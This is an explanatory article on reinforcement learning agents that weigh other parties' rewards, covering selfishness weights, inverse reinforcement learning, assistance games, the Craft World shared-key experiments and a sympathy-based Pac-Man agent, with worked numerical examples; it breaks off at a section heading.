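# Considerate robots: learning agents that weigh their own goals against those of the people around them

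## What it means for a learning robot to be considerate

A considerate agent is a robot or program that pursues its own task while giving some weight to how others fare. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers usually write that reward for the agent's own task and leave out its effects on others. Suppose a workshop has one screwdriver. A robot has just used it to finish a cabinet and only has to drive to its charging dock, but a person will soon need the screwdriver to put up a shelf. If the designer rewards the robot only for finishing the cabinet and docking quickly, returning the screwdriver to the rack takes time and earns nothing. The robot drives off with it, because the reward doesn't count the morning the person will waste.

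In a simulation in *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), the first agent carried off the only shared key until the researchers put a fixed weight, a "caring coefficient", on the next agent's welfare. A designer could instead penalise a specific act, such as keeping a shared screwdriver, but leaving a ladder across a doorway would then need its own penalty. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) gives another example, in which a reward for cleaning a room does not discourage a robot from vacuuming up the cat. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a machine might harm those around it, so researchers are looking for a general term in the reward that stands for other parties' interests.

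### How a reward becomes behaviour

A *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, which here means the positions of the robot and the screwdriver. An *action* is a move the robot can make. After each action, the world enters a new state and the robot receives a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward now is usually worth more than the same reward later, so a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where γ, the *discount factor*, is between 0 and 1.

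In the workshop example, the robot loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 for reaching the dock, and γ is 0.9. The robot stands at the cabinet, with the dock one step to the left and the rack one step to the right. Going straight to the dock yields −1 + 10 = 9. Going by way of the rack yields −1 for the first step, −0.9 for the discounted step back, and 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 for then going to the dock, a total of 5.39. These two totals are values of the *Q-function*, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state and acting well from then on. A new robot doesn't have these values. In Q-learning, the textbook method, it begins with arbitrary estimates. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate for the state it has reached. Once the estimates settle, the policy is to take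 the action with the highest Q-value, so the robot takes the screwdriver straight to the dock.

### Adding the other's reward

The commonest remedy is to train the robot on a mixture:

combined reward = β × own reward + (1 − β) × the other's reward

The selfishness weight, β, ranges from 0, where the robot considers only the other party, to 1, where it does ordinary reinforcement learning. Bussmann and colleagues used such a weight in 2019, and Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues built their agents on this form of the formula in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). Suppose the person gains 10 points the moment the screwdriver is back on the rack. Driving straight off is now worth 9β, and returning the screwdriver first is worth 5.39β + 10(1 − β). At β = 0.9 the robot still drives off (8.1 against 5.85), but at β = 0.5 it goes to the rack first (4.5 against 7.7). The robot's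 choice switches abruptly at about β = 0.73, so lowering β from 0.9 to 0.74 does not change its behavior.

Consideration can be costly to the agent that shows it. Bussmann and colleagues put a robot and a randomly wandering cat into a gridworld, a simulated room of square cells, where either could harm the other in a collision. The robot earned a point for every step it survived, up to 500, and a cat that came to harm vanished from the room, taking with it the only danger there. Harming the cat was therefore good for the robot. With lower settings of β the robot harmed fewer cats, but it also learned more slowly and survived less well for much of its training, though it did eventually find ways to stay alive and leave the cat alone. (It had some help: the program told it where the cat was even when the cat was out of its sight.)

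The formula leaves open how the agent knows the other's reward, who sets the weight, and what reference point to use when measuring harm.

The workshop example took the person's 10 points as given, but real rewards are hidden. People don't say how much they want a screwdriver, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) points out that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. An agent can guess another's reward by working out what it would gain in the other's place, as Bussmann's robot did with the cat, or by watching how the other behaves.

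*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out from someone's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. The algorithm searches for a reward under which the observed behaviour would have been the best choice, or close to it. If a person walks past the hammer and picks up the screwdriver, a reward for having the screwdriver fits, but so does a reward for clearing the rack. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two weaknesses of the classical method. The method assumes that the person acts optimally, and it needs a further rule for choosing among rewards because many usually fit. Later versions assume only that people take better actions more often than worse ones.

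Another problem is that we cannot infer the size of a person's rewards from optimal behaviour alone, because multiplying them all by ten leaves the best course of action unchanged. The mixture depends on that size. If we write the person's gain as 1 point instead of 10, the robot returns the screwdriver only when β is below about 0.22. For simplicity, Senadeera and colleagues rescale the inferred rewards to the same overall size as the agent's own. This is a reasonable convention for treating the two parties as equals, but it does not measure how much anything matters to either of them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list the problem of scale as a limitation of their own method and call it a classic philosophical one.

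An agent can understand another party well without being considerate, because it can use that understanding to exploit them. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) tests the effects of understanding a partner and valuing its welfare in a repeated game between simulated agents. Better inference about the partner improved cooperation only modestly. Pairs that used the same inference method and also put positive weight on the partner's welfare settled into lasting mutual cooperation.

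In most designs, the programmer sets a fixed weight for the other party's interests, though Senadeera and colleagues let it vary with the situation. Either way, somebody has decided how much those interests count, usually without asking that party.

The reference point, which is easier to overlook, determines whether a robot that hangs the screwdriver back on the rack has done the person a favour or only avoided harm. If the screwdriver was there before the robot came, driving off with it leaves the person worse off. If the robot brought its own, driving off with it takes nothing from anyone, and leaving it behind would be a gift. The combined reward is the same in both cases, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant that distinguishes them. It credits the agent with the other's prospects at the start or after the agent has finished, whichever is lower, so the agent loses by doing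 damage and gains nothing by giving gifts. The objective designed for a "courteous" car similarly counts only the inconvenience that the car itself causes.

### The same weight as an angle

Psychologists were measuring this trade-off in people well before engineers wrote it into rewards. They call it *social value orientation* and express it as an angle, with 0° for someone who considers only their own outcome and 45° for someone who weighs their own and the other person's equally. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a test in which a person makes six choices about dividing money with a stranger. In one, the person keeps some amount between 50 and 100, and the stranger gets 150 minus that amount. The researchers separately average what the person kept and what the stranger got across the six choices, subtract 50 from each average, and take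 the angle whose tangent is the second result divided by the first. They class a person as altruistic above 57.15°, prosocial from 22.45° to 57.15°, individualistic from −12.04° to 22.45°, and competitive below −12.04°, meaning willing to give something up so that the other person ends up further behind.

The participants had real money at stake. Across three different tests of 56 participants at a European university, about 59% came out prosocial and 35% individualistic. The angle was stable from one week to the next (a correlation of 0.915), but it predicted behaviour only moderately. Among 100 other participants, it correlated at 0.24 with the choice to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

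Mohamed and colleagues write a robot's reward using the angle φ, with weight cos φ on the agent's own outcome and sin φ on the average outcome of the others. The second weight divided by the first is tan φ, which Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) use as the weight a person puts on someone else's outcome. In the combined reward the same ratio is (1 − β)/β, so β = 1/(1 + tan φ). An angle of 0° corresponds to β = 1, and 45° to β = 0.5. The workshop robot's switching point of β = 0.73 corresponds to about 20°, which would count as individualistic in a human test-taker. Even a fairly selfish robot therefore brings the screwdriver back, because it loses little by the detour and the person gains a lot. Negative angles, where the other's loss becomes the agent's gain, correspond to a β above 1, so a β between 0 and 1 cannot express that kind of spite.

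### Harm, help and agents with no task of their own

The weight a robot gives to others' goals serves different purposes depending on how the two parties can affect each other. Senadeera and colleagues distinguish an *adversarial setting*, in which the agents can harm each other, from an *assistive setting*, in which neither can harm the other but one would benefit from the other's help. The robot and the cat are in an adversarial setting. Both settings have a *learning agent*, which the designers train, and an *independent agent*, which follows a fixed way of acting and stands in for a human. Keeping the independent agent fixed is partly a convenience, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give a practical reason for it. A robot cannot compel people to cooperate, so it should learn to be considerate towards people who don't change their behaviour. Senadeera and colleagues also assume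 that at least one course of action completes the agent's own task while helping the other or sparing it harm. Where no such course exists, being considerate requires the agent to leave its task unfinished rather than just take longer over it.

An agent with β = 0 has nothing of its own to give up. Researchers have studied such pure helpers separately, above all in the *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The robot assigns probabilities to the possible rewards and updates them as it watches the human. If it infers that the human wants coffee, it should fetch the coffee without starting to want any itself. Because the reward is shared, the human benefits from teaching the robot, for example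 by showing it where the spare beans are even though that delays the coffee, and the robot benefits from learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting efficiently, as though no robot were there, is not in general the human's best strategy. The robot has to weigh competing goals only when there is a second human. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the robot must then combine conflicting rewards, and that people can gain by misrepresenting what they want.

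Assistance games are hard to compute, because the robot has to plan over everything it might yet learn about the goal. Shortcuts can fail badly, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with a simulated robot and human who build one of two shapes out of blocks. The shape the human wants needs the next block on the side, while for the other shape the side and the top are equally good. The human puts the block on the side. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assigns this move a probability of one if the human wants the first shape and one half if the human wants the second, so its belief in the right shape rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b was below one third, the new belief is still below one half, and the robot finishes the wrong shape whatever the human does. A robot that interprets the move as a deliberate signal avoids this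 error. On a much larger scale, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Their method predicts the goal and the human's next moves, then uses those predictions to plan. Human players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

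Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained an agent to help another without using the other agent's goal. Their altruistic agent is rewarded for giving the other agent, the "leader", more choices, on the theory that having options is useful for almost any purpose. In the simplest version, the reward is the number of different states the leader can reach within a set number of steps. Other versions measure how evenly the leader's possible next states or actions are spread. All the agents were simulated. In one gridworld, the leader needed to pass through a door that stayed open only while the altruist stood on a switch, and an altruist that looked far enough ahead did so. In a foraging game, the altruist helped the leader about as well as an agent trained on the leader's actual reward. In a game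 of tag, a team of three altruists protected the leader better than a team trained on the leader's actual reward, perhaps because the leader's choices change at every step while being caught is rare. For both of those games, though, the researchers computed the leader's choices directly from its policy, which no robot could do with a person. Giving the leader more choices also doesn't always help it. When the researchers put the leader's apple at the end of a dead-end corridor, an altruist with a short look-ahead blocked the entrance because a dead end offers few places to go.

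## A fixed weight on the other's welfare: the shared key in Craft World

Many of the people a household robot inconveniences arrive only after it has finished. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed their method for this case. Their running example is a kitchen shared by university students. The robot cooks alone until it reaches a *terminal state*, in which its task is over and it can receive no more reward. Then someone else comes in to cook. The designers can't train that person, so they can influence only the state in which the robot leaves the kitchen.

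To measure how good that state is, they use a *value function*. The Q-function scores an action, while a value function V scores a state: V(s) is the total future reward that somebody can expect from state s onwards, given how they behave. A kitchen with the salt on the shelf has a higher value for the next cook than one with no salt. The learning agent then receives

before the last step: α₁ × own reward

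at the last step: α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × F(s′)

Here s′ is the state in which the agent finishes, γ is the discount factor, and F(s′) summarises how good s′ is for whoever comes next. The designer chooses fixed values for the caring coefficients α₁ and α₂. Only their ratio affects the agent's behaviour, and α₂/α₁ corresponds to (1 − β)/β in the combined reward, so equal coefficients are equivalent to β = 0.5.

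The robot may not know who is coming or what they want, so the designer supplies a list of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. The list can represent several people, several guesses about one person, or a mixture. The calculation is the same in each case, so a 30% chance that the next cook needs the oven counts as much as knowing that three in ten cooks will need it.

### Other people are not copies of the robot

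The method grew out of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), which gave an agent extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks in the same place later. An agent that breaks a vase can never put flowers in it, so it loses some of that extra reward. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead based the extra reward on what other people would still be able to do, and compared the two approaches in four simulated kitchen scenarios, with both coefficients set to 1. Each pair of numbers below gives the extra steps for the robot and then for the next cook, compared with a cook who starts in the original kitchen and considers nobody else.

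| Scenario | Own reward only | Robot's own future tasks | Next cook's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad scenario the robot only has to close the fridge, which it would want closed for itself too. In the peanut scenario the next cook has an allergy and the robot doesn't. A robot that imagines itself as the next cook wipes the kitchen down in one step, but the allergic cook needs it disinfected, which takes two. In the salt scenario the robot is tall and may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter person needs an extra step to get it. In the cookies scenario the robot turns on an oven it isn't using, which saves the next cook two steps of preheating rather than preventing a harm. The researchers designed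 these scenarios to bring out the differences. Their version of the older method also leaves out the reference point that Krakovna and colleagues added to it.

### Average, worst case, or no worse than before

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define F in three ways, where s₀ is the state in which the agent started:

average: F(s′) = Σ P(V) × V(s′)

worst case: F(s′) = the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0

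no worse than before: F(s′) = Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀))

The average version rewards the agent for helping and penalizes it for harming. The worst-case version uses only the value function that gives the final state the lowest value. The no-worse-than-before version gives the agent no credit for improvements.

An invented example shows how the three can give different results. Three people will enter a corridor at cells 1, 2 and 9, and each wants a doll that now lies at cell 7. Each person loses one point per step. We ignore the robot's own steps.

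| Where the robot leaves the doll | Distances | Average | Worst case | Average with no credit for improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 1, 0, 7 | **2.67** | 7 | 6 |
| Cell 5 | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 | **4** | 5 |
| Cell 7 | 6, 5, 2 | 4.33 | 6 | **4.33** |

For the last column, we take the longer of each person's old and new distances. Moving the doll to cell 2 saves the first two people five steps each, but the robot gets no credit for that and loses five points for the person at cell 9, so it leaves the doll where it is.

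The researchers' own test used six agents in a gridworld, each with its own door. Each agent's goal was to play with a doll and leave by the door it came in. The learning agent went first, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10. With the average version, it left the doll near the majority of the agents. With the worst-case version, it left the doll where the farthest agent's walk was as short as possible. With the no-worse-than-before version, it put the doll back where it had found it, because any move would have made things worse for agent 6. An agent with the older, self-regarding extra reward left the doll at its own door, and an agent with no extra reward took it away.

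In the worst-case version, a value function with a probability of one in a million can determine the result as easily as a near-certain one, and the result will usually depend on a person whose rewards happen to have large negative numbers. The no-worse-than-before version stops the agent from offsetting one person's loss with another's gain, but it compares totals, so the agent may still harm somebody if it does them enough good to make up for it, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noted in their 2021 preprint. The agent may also lose reward for changes it didn't cause, a drawback of starting-state comparisons that *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) points out.

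### Who gets which coefficient

The designer can also give each person a separate coefficient αᵢ, multiply each person's average value by it, and add up the results. In the garden example, three agents walk one after another from the same corner to the same exit, and each loses a point per step. The shortest path crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 points if someone walks through it. Agent 1 is the learner and gives itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1.

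If agent 1 gives agent 2's welfare a coefficient of 0, it walks through the garden. At 1 it goes round, because the detour takes fewer than 20 points from its score, and trespassing would take 20 from agent 2's. At 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence. The fence helps agent 2 only because agent 3 would otherwise take the short path. Preventing that trespass is worth 20 points to agent 1 at a coefficient of 1 and 200 at 10, so the fence becomes worthwhile at about 2.5, or slightly more once we count agent 3's extra steps. Agent 3 has to walk further only because its coefficient is lower than agent 2's.

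At the other extreme, an assistant's objective can give a person no weight at all. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help one user in a small gridworld while a bystander pursued its own goals. They measured the bystander's *empowerment*, meaning how much its actions affect the state of the world three steps later. In 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and powers, the bystander had less empowerment than when the assistant moved at random. The highest figure came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps, which they did when it moved near the user.

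In a follow-up test, Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander equal weight. Equal weighting raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where an assistant devoted to the user had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user collected less reward. They conclude that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

### The shared key

The coefficient α₂ is easier to interpret as a limit on how many extra steps the agent will take to help others. In one test by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the agent had to leave the key to a mail room in one of three places. Two of the five possible next users could enter the nearest place, four could enter the second, and all five could reach the farthest. The extra reward was α₂ times the fraction of users who could get the key. Choosing the farthest place over the second therefore added 0.2α₂, or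 1 point when α₂ = 5 and 5 points when α₂ = 25. Each step subtracted a point, and the agent used the nearest place at α₂ = 1, the second at 5 and the farthest at 25.

The experiment with the clearest numbers uses Craft World, a gridworld modelled on the video game Minecraft. To make a box, an agent needs wood, a hammer and a key to the factory. There is only one key, and an agent can put it down only at two storage points, one near the entrance and one near the exit. In the 2021 preprint's version, two agents start together at the entrance, and each has to make a box and leave. Because they act at the same time, the learning agent has to consider the other's prospects during the task rather than at the end. At every step, it receives α₁ times its own reward plus α₂ times the reward of the other, independent agent, with α₁ = 1.

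The independent agent follows a fixed rule. It fetches the key if the key is available, then the hammer, then the wood, and makes its box. It then puts the key at the storage point near the exit and leaves. If somebody else has the key, it collects the hammer and wood and waits at that storage point. If the key never comes back, it loses 100 points.

After training, the learning agent settled on one of three courses, depending on α₂.

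| Learning agent's course | Its own return | Independent agent's return | Total | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the key | −24 | −123 | −147 | −24 − 123α₂ |
| Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 | −25 − 33α₂ |
| Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 | −33 − 25α₂ |

The agent picks the course with the highest weighted sum, so it switches where two sums are equal. For keeping and returning the key:

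−24 − 123α₂ = −25 − 33α₂, so 90α₂ = 1 and α₂ = 1/90, or about 0.011.

Returning the key costs the learning agent 1 point and saves the other 90, so even a tiny coefficient is enough. In the notation of the previous section, the agent returns the key at any β below about 0.989. For returning the key and waiting:

−25 − 33α₂ = −33 − 25α₂, so 8α₂ = 8 and α₂ = 1.

When the weight is above 1, the learning agent waits and lets the other go first. This lowers its score by 8 points and raises the other's by 8, so the total stays at −58.

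Between 1/90 and 1 the agent's behaviour doesn't change, which helps a designer who has to guess the coefficient. But the range is that wide mostly because the researchers set the penalty for failure at 100 points. If they had set it at 20, the independent agent would have ended on −43 instead of −123, returning the key would have saved it only 10 points, and the switching point would have been 1/10. Waiting also depends on the independent agent's rule, which makes it put the key back. If it had kept the key, a learning agent that waited would never have made its box.

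In the version where the agents come one after another, the first agent can also carry extra wood and an extra hammer to the factory for its successor, at a penalty of 12 points for leaving the extra wood. The researchers trained it with values of α₂ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. At low values it returned the key, but at high values it carried materials and the average reward of the two agents fell. This is because, with α₁ = 1 and no discounting, a coefficient of 1 makes the agent's objective exactly the sum of the two rewards. Above 1, the agent will give up more than one point to save the other a single point. A designer might still want that if the other's rewards are on a smaller scale than they should be.

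None of these experiments involved people. The programs used Q-learning in deterministic worlds, so the results show what the objectives lead to when the agent learns them properly, but they are weak evidence of whether a robot could learn them that well in a real kitchen.

### Where the method can go wrong

A penalty that comes only when an agent finishes gives it a reason not to finish. Suppose that γ = 0.9, the agent loses 1 point per step, α₂ = 1, and the next person can expect −33 wherever the agent stops. Finishing on the next step yields −1 + 0.9 × (−33) = −30.7, while wandering forever yields −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10, so the agent wanders. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this problem and prove that it disappears if there is no discounting (γ = 1), every step loses points, and some policy always finishes eventually. Endless wandering then loses infinitely many points,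 while finishing loses a finite number. Their experiments did not use discounting, but many practical systems do.

Getting the list of other people's value functions is a harder problem. In most of the tests, the researchers trained the other agents first and gave their value functions to the learning agent. For real settings they suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they tried none of these. Mistakes in the list could be worse than indifference, and the robot that puts the salt on the top shelf is a mild example. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a workshop version of the same work, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong list might cause extra harm in a misguided effort to help.

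People also act on their beliefs, which may be false. In a talk called *Epistemic Side Effects*, Sheila McIlraith, one of the four researchers, extended the approach to changes in other people's beliefs. If someone secretly eats the cake in the fridge, the person who planned to have it after dinner still believes it is there. Even a true statement can do harm, as when someone who doesn't know about the pandemic hears that the mall is open and goes. In Craft World the independent agent always knows where to wait for the key, but a person whose robot had put it in an unfamiliar place would have to search for it.

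The designer can also make α₂ negative, so that the agent gains when others lose. The researchers mention a harmless use, in which an agent builds a fence to stop a deer from eating the vegetables, but warn that somebody could use the same setting to hurt people on purpose. In the key game, such an agent would be hard to spot because it keeps the key, just as an indifferent agent does. At α₂ = −1, the weighted sums are 99 for keeping the key, 8 for returning it and −8 for waiting.

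Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study the reverse problem of inferring the weight, which can be negative, zero or positive, from behaviour. They show that observing one group of agents generally leaves several explanations open, and that observing the same agents with different partners reduces the ambiguity. If each agent appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, an observer can recover what every agent wants for itself, up to a constant. Without these additional observations, trying to build an altruistic agent from the ambiguous estimates sometimes produced a hostile one.

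Some designers may not want a weighted sum because it lets the agent accept any harm to the other if preventing it would lose the agent enough reward. At α₂ = 0.5 the learning agent returns the key because it loses only 1 point by doing so. If it lost 100 points by returning the key and 100 by waiting for it, it would keep the key and let the other fail. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes an agent that does not make this trade-off. A "mother" first teaches it a measure of care, which it uses to score the available actions. It may then take only actions that score at least one half, or the highest-scoring one if none does, and its own values decide among those. Its own reward never trains the measure of care, so the agent cannot learn to care less when caring lowers its reward. The designer chooses a threshold instead of a coefficient, and the agent's conduct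 depends heavily on what the mother taught it.

### From considerate to "pluralistically aligned"

The same four researchers returned to the method in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), when more people were building AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision. They present it as a way to act well among people who want different things. They define a well-aligned agent as one that pursues its own goals in a way that contributes to the welfare of the whole group and protects other people's ability to pursue theirs. The agent need not adopt anyone's preferences or follow social norms, although it will often end up doing so. A robot chef in a dormitory would leave some milk for others because they may need it, whether or not the kitchen has a rule about it.

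The 2024 paper reuses the 2022 formulas under new names and has no new experiments. It also reuses the garden, with agents 2 and 3 now called Alice and Bob. The changes are mostly in whom to weigh and how. A coefficient can now belong to a subgroup as well as to an individual. The 2022 paper had already suggested considering only whoever ends up worst off. The 2024 paper adds the *generalised Gini* rule, which gives larger coefficients to those with lower expected returns. The rule falls between the plain sum, which has equal coefficients, and concern for the worst-off alone, which puts all the weight on the lowest return. It also bases a person's weight on how badly they are doing rather than on who they are, which would make it harder to favour Alice over Bob by name.

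Alamdari and colleagues suggest a vote to resolve disagreements within a subgroup. Many voting methods need only each person's ranking of the outcomes, so nobody gains influence by having larger utility values. The designer still has to decide how to weigh the subgroups against each other and against the agent's own task. The definition also doesn't always determine which outcome to choose. In the key game, returning the key and waiting for it give the same total, so somebody has to decide who waits eight steps.

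## A weight that changes with the situation: Pac-Man and the locked door

A fixed weight is the same whether an agent is about to hurt someone or get hurt. In *Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Senadeera (2022) calls this weight a key limitation of earlier designs because it cannot adapt to what is happening in the game. Senadeera and colleagues designed their "sympathy framework" so that the weight could differ between the two situations. The agent recalculates its selfishness weight, β, for every action, using its estimates of how well the next state serves each party.

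The researchers tested the framework in an adversarial version of Pac-Man and in an assistive game with a locked door. No humans took part. The independent agent is a ghost in the adversarial game and a second pellet collector in the assistive one. It follows a fixed rule with some random moves, and the learning agent can see its moves but not its reward.

### Inferring a reward from the ghost's moves

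The learning agent first has to estimate what the other wants. It uses *cascaded supervised inverse reinforcement learning*, which splits the problem into two ordinary learning tasks, one feeding into the other (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013, *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*).

In the first task, a program learns to predict the other agent's action from the state. It gives each possible action a score, and the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its score. If moving towards Pac-Man scores 3 and moving away scores 1, the predicted probability that the ghost approaches is about 88%. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* points out that these scores resemble Q-values, since an agent with a Q-function also takes the action with the highest number. The method therefore treats the scores as the other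 agent's Q-function.

The second task turns the scores into rewards. Subtracting the discounted value of the best next action from a Q-value leaves the immediate reward:

inferred reward = Q(s, a) − γ × the best Q in the next state

If the ghost's move scores 3, the best move on its next turn scores 2, and γ is 0.9, the inferred reward is 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2. The program then fits these rewards using one weight for each event on a short list. In Pac-Man the events are eating a pellet, winning, harming the ghost, getting killed, and a step in which none of these happens.

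Unlike many other methods, this one does not have to solve the whole game again for each reward it considers. Klein and colleagues tested it on a driving simulator and on a standard exercise with a car on a hill. They also proved that the observed behaviour is close to optimal for the reward the method finds. That guarantee is useful for imitating a driver, but Senadeera and colleagues need more from the reward, because their agent uses it to judge how much the ghost gains or loses.

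Before mixing the two rewards, they rescale the ghost's weights so that their absolute values add up to the same total as Pac-Man's. Pac-Man gets 10 points for a pellet, 100 for winning, 50 for harming the ghost, −500 for getting killed and −1 for an uneventful step, so the total is 661, most of it from the penalty for getting killed. If the designers raised that penalty to 1,000, the ghost's weights would grow by about 76%, even though the ghost had behaved as before.

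### How the agent sets β

The learning agent trains two Q-functions side by side on the same moves. The selfish one learns from the agent's own reward, and the sympathetic one learns from the combined reward, with the rescaled inferred reward as the other's. The agent acts on the sympathetic Q-function and needs the selfish one only to estimate its own prospects. It then calculates β in two steps:

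ρ = (other's prospects − own prospects) / the largest such gap among the available actions

β = sigmoid(c × ρ), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

"Prospects" means the highest Q-value in the state that follows the agent's action. For the denominator, another network predicts where each available action would lead, and the agent takes the largest gap regardless of sign. If those predictions are accurate, ρ lies between −1 and 1. The sigmoid maps 0 to 0.5, large positive numbers to nearly 1 and large negative numbers to nearly 0. The designer sets c, which controls how sharply β reacts. At c = 0, β is always 0.5, and at very high values of c, β jumps between 0 and 1.

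Suppose Pac-Man makes a move that lets the ghost catch it. The ghost's prospects are now good and Pac-Man's are terrible, so ρ is positive, β rises and Pac-Man counts mostly its own loss. If β were low, Pac-Man would give more weight to the ghost's success than to its own death. Senadeera and colleagues wanted to rule out such excessive sympathy, which they illustrate with an agent eaten by a predator. When a move leaves the ghost badly off and Pac-Man well off, β falls and Pac-Man counts mostly the ghost's loss.

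In both cases the party with the worse prospects gets the larger weight, much as under the generalised Gini rule, and c sets how strongly the formula favours that party.

One odd consequence of the formula is that the size of the stakes doesn't affect the weights. Suppose Pac-Man has three moves, and the gaps between the ghost's prospects and Pac-Man's are 40, −10 and −20. Dividing by 40 gives ρ = 1, −0.25 and −0.5, and at c = 1 the weights are 0.73, 0.44 and 0.38. Gaps of 0.4, −0.1 and −0.2 would be divided by 0.4 and give the same weights. The agent can therefore swing between selfishness and sympathy over a difference that hardly matters to either party.

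The formula also compares how well off the two parties are, not how the action affects them. If the ghost will be 40 points worse off than Pac-Man whatever Pac-Man does, every move gets ρ = −1 and the lowest available β. Pac-Man then gives the ghost extra weight for a disadvantage that Pac-Man didn't cause and can't change.

How the other agent behaves doesn't matter either. A ghost that has spent the whole game hunting Pac-Man gets as much consideration as a harmless one in the same position. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead bases a changing weight on the other's conduct. Its agents give part of their reward to fellow players as gifts. Each agent judges how friendly another player is by estimating how things would have gone if that player had acted differently, and adjusts its gifts accordingly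 so that others can't exploit it.

### Sparing the ghost

Pac-Man has to eat all the pellets in a maze without getting caught. On each move, the ghost chases Pac-Man with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise moves at random. After eating a large "power pellet", Pac-Man can harm the ghost for a limited time. Doing so earns the 50 points and sends the ghost back to its starting place, so a selfish Pac-Man has a reason to hunt the ghost even though it can win without doing so. Pac-Man sees a window of seven by seven cells around itself. It also receives both characters' positions and whether a power pellet is active.

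Senadeera and colleagues used three mazes, called tiny, small and medium. The two larger ones had two power pellets each. They set c to 1 and compared the sympathetic Pac-Man with a fully selfish one (β = 1), a fully altruistic one (β = 0) and several with fixed weights in between. In all three mazes, the sympathetic Pac-Man won often and harmed the ghost fewer times than the selfish one did. Some fixed weights also combined many wins with little harm, while others led to too few wins or too much harm. So the changing weight didn't achieve anything that a fixed weight couldn't, but it saves the designer from having to find a good fixed weight by trial and error. The designer still has to choose c.

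The table shows Pac-Man's actual rewards beside the rescaled rewards that the method inferred for the ghost.

| Event | Pac-Man's own reward | Ghost's inferred reward, tiny maze | Ghost's inferred reward, small maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man eats a pellet | 10 | −29 | −17 |
| Pac-Man wins | 100 | −14 | −17 |
| Pac-Man harms the ghost | 50 | −290 | −150 |
| The ghost kills Pac-Man | −500 | 28 | 75 |
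| Uneventful step | −1 | −257 | −224 |

In the tiny maze, β averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost. The 50 points for harming it therefore became

0.27 × 50 + 0.73 × (−290) = 13.5 − 211.7, or about −198.

A fixed weight β would also turn the 50 points into a net loss if it were low enough. The gain and the harm balance when 50β = 290(1 − β), which gives β = 290/340, or about 0.85. Above that, the agent still comes out ahead by harming the ghost. In the small maze, where the inferred harm is only 150, they balance at β = 0.75.

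When Pac-Man got killed, β averaged 0.86, so its death counted as 0.86 × (−500) + 0.14 × 28, or about −426. With a fixed β of 0.5, it would have counted as −236. The changing weight nearly doubles the penalty for dying, which matters when the agent compares death with other outcomes. But the ghost's inferred gain from killing Pac-Man was only 28, so the death would have counted as a gain only with a fixed β below about 0.05, and the excessive sympathy that worried the researchers was unlikely here.

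### A penalty for every step

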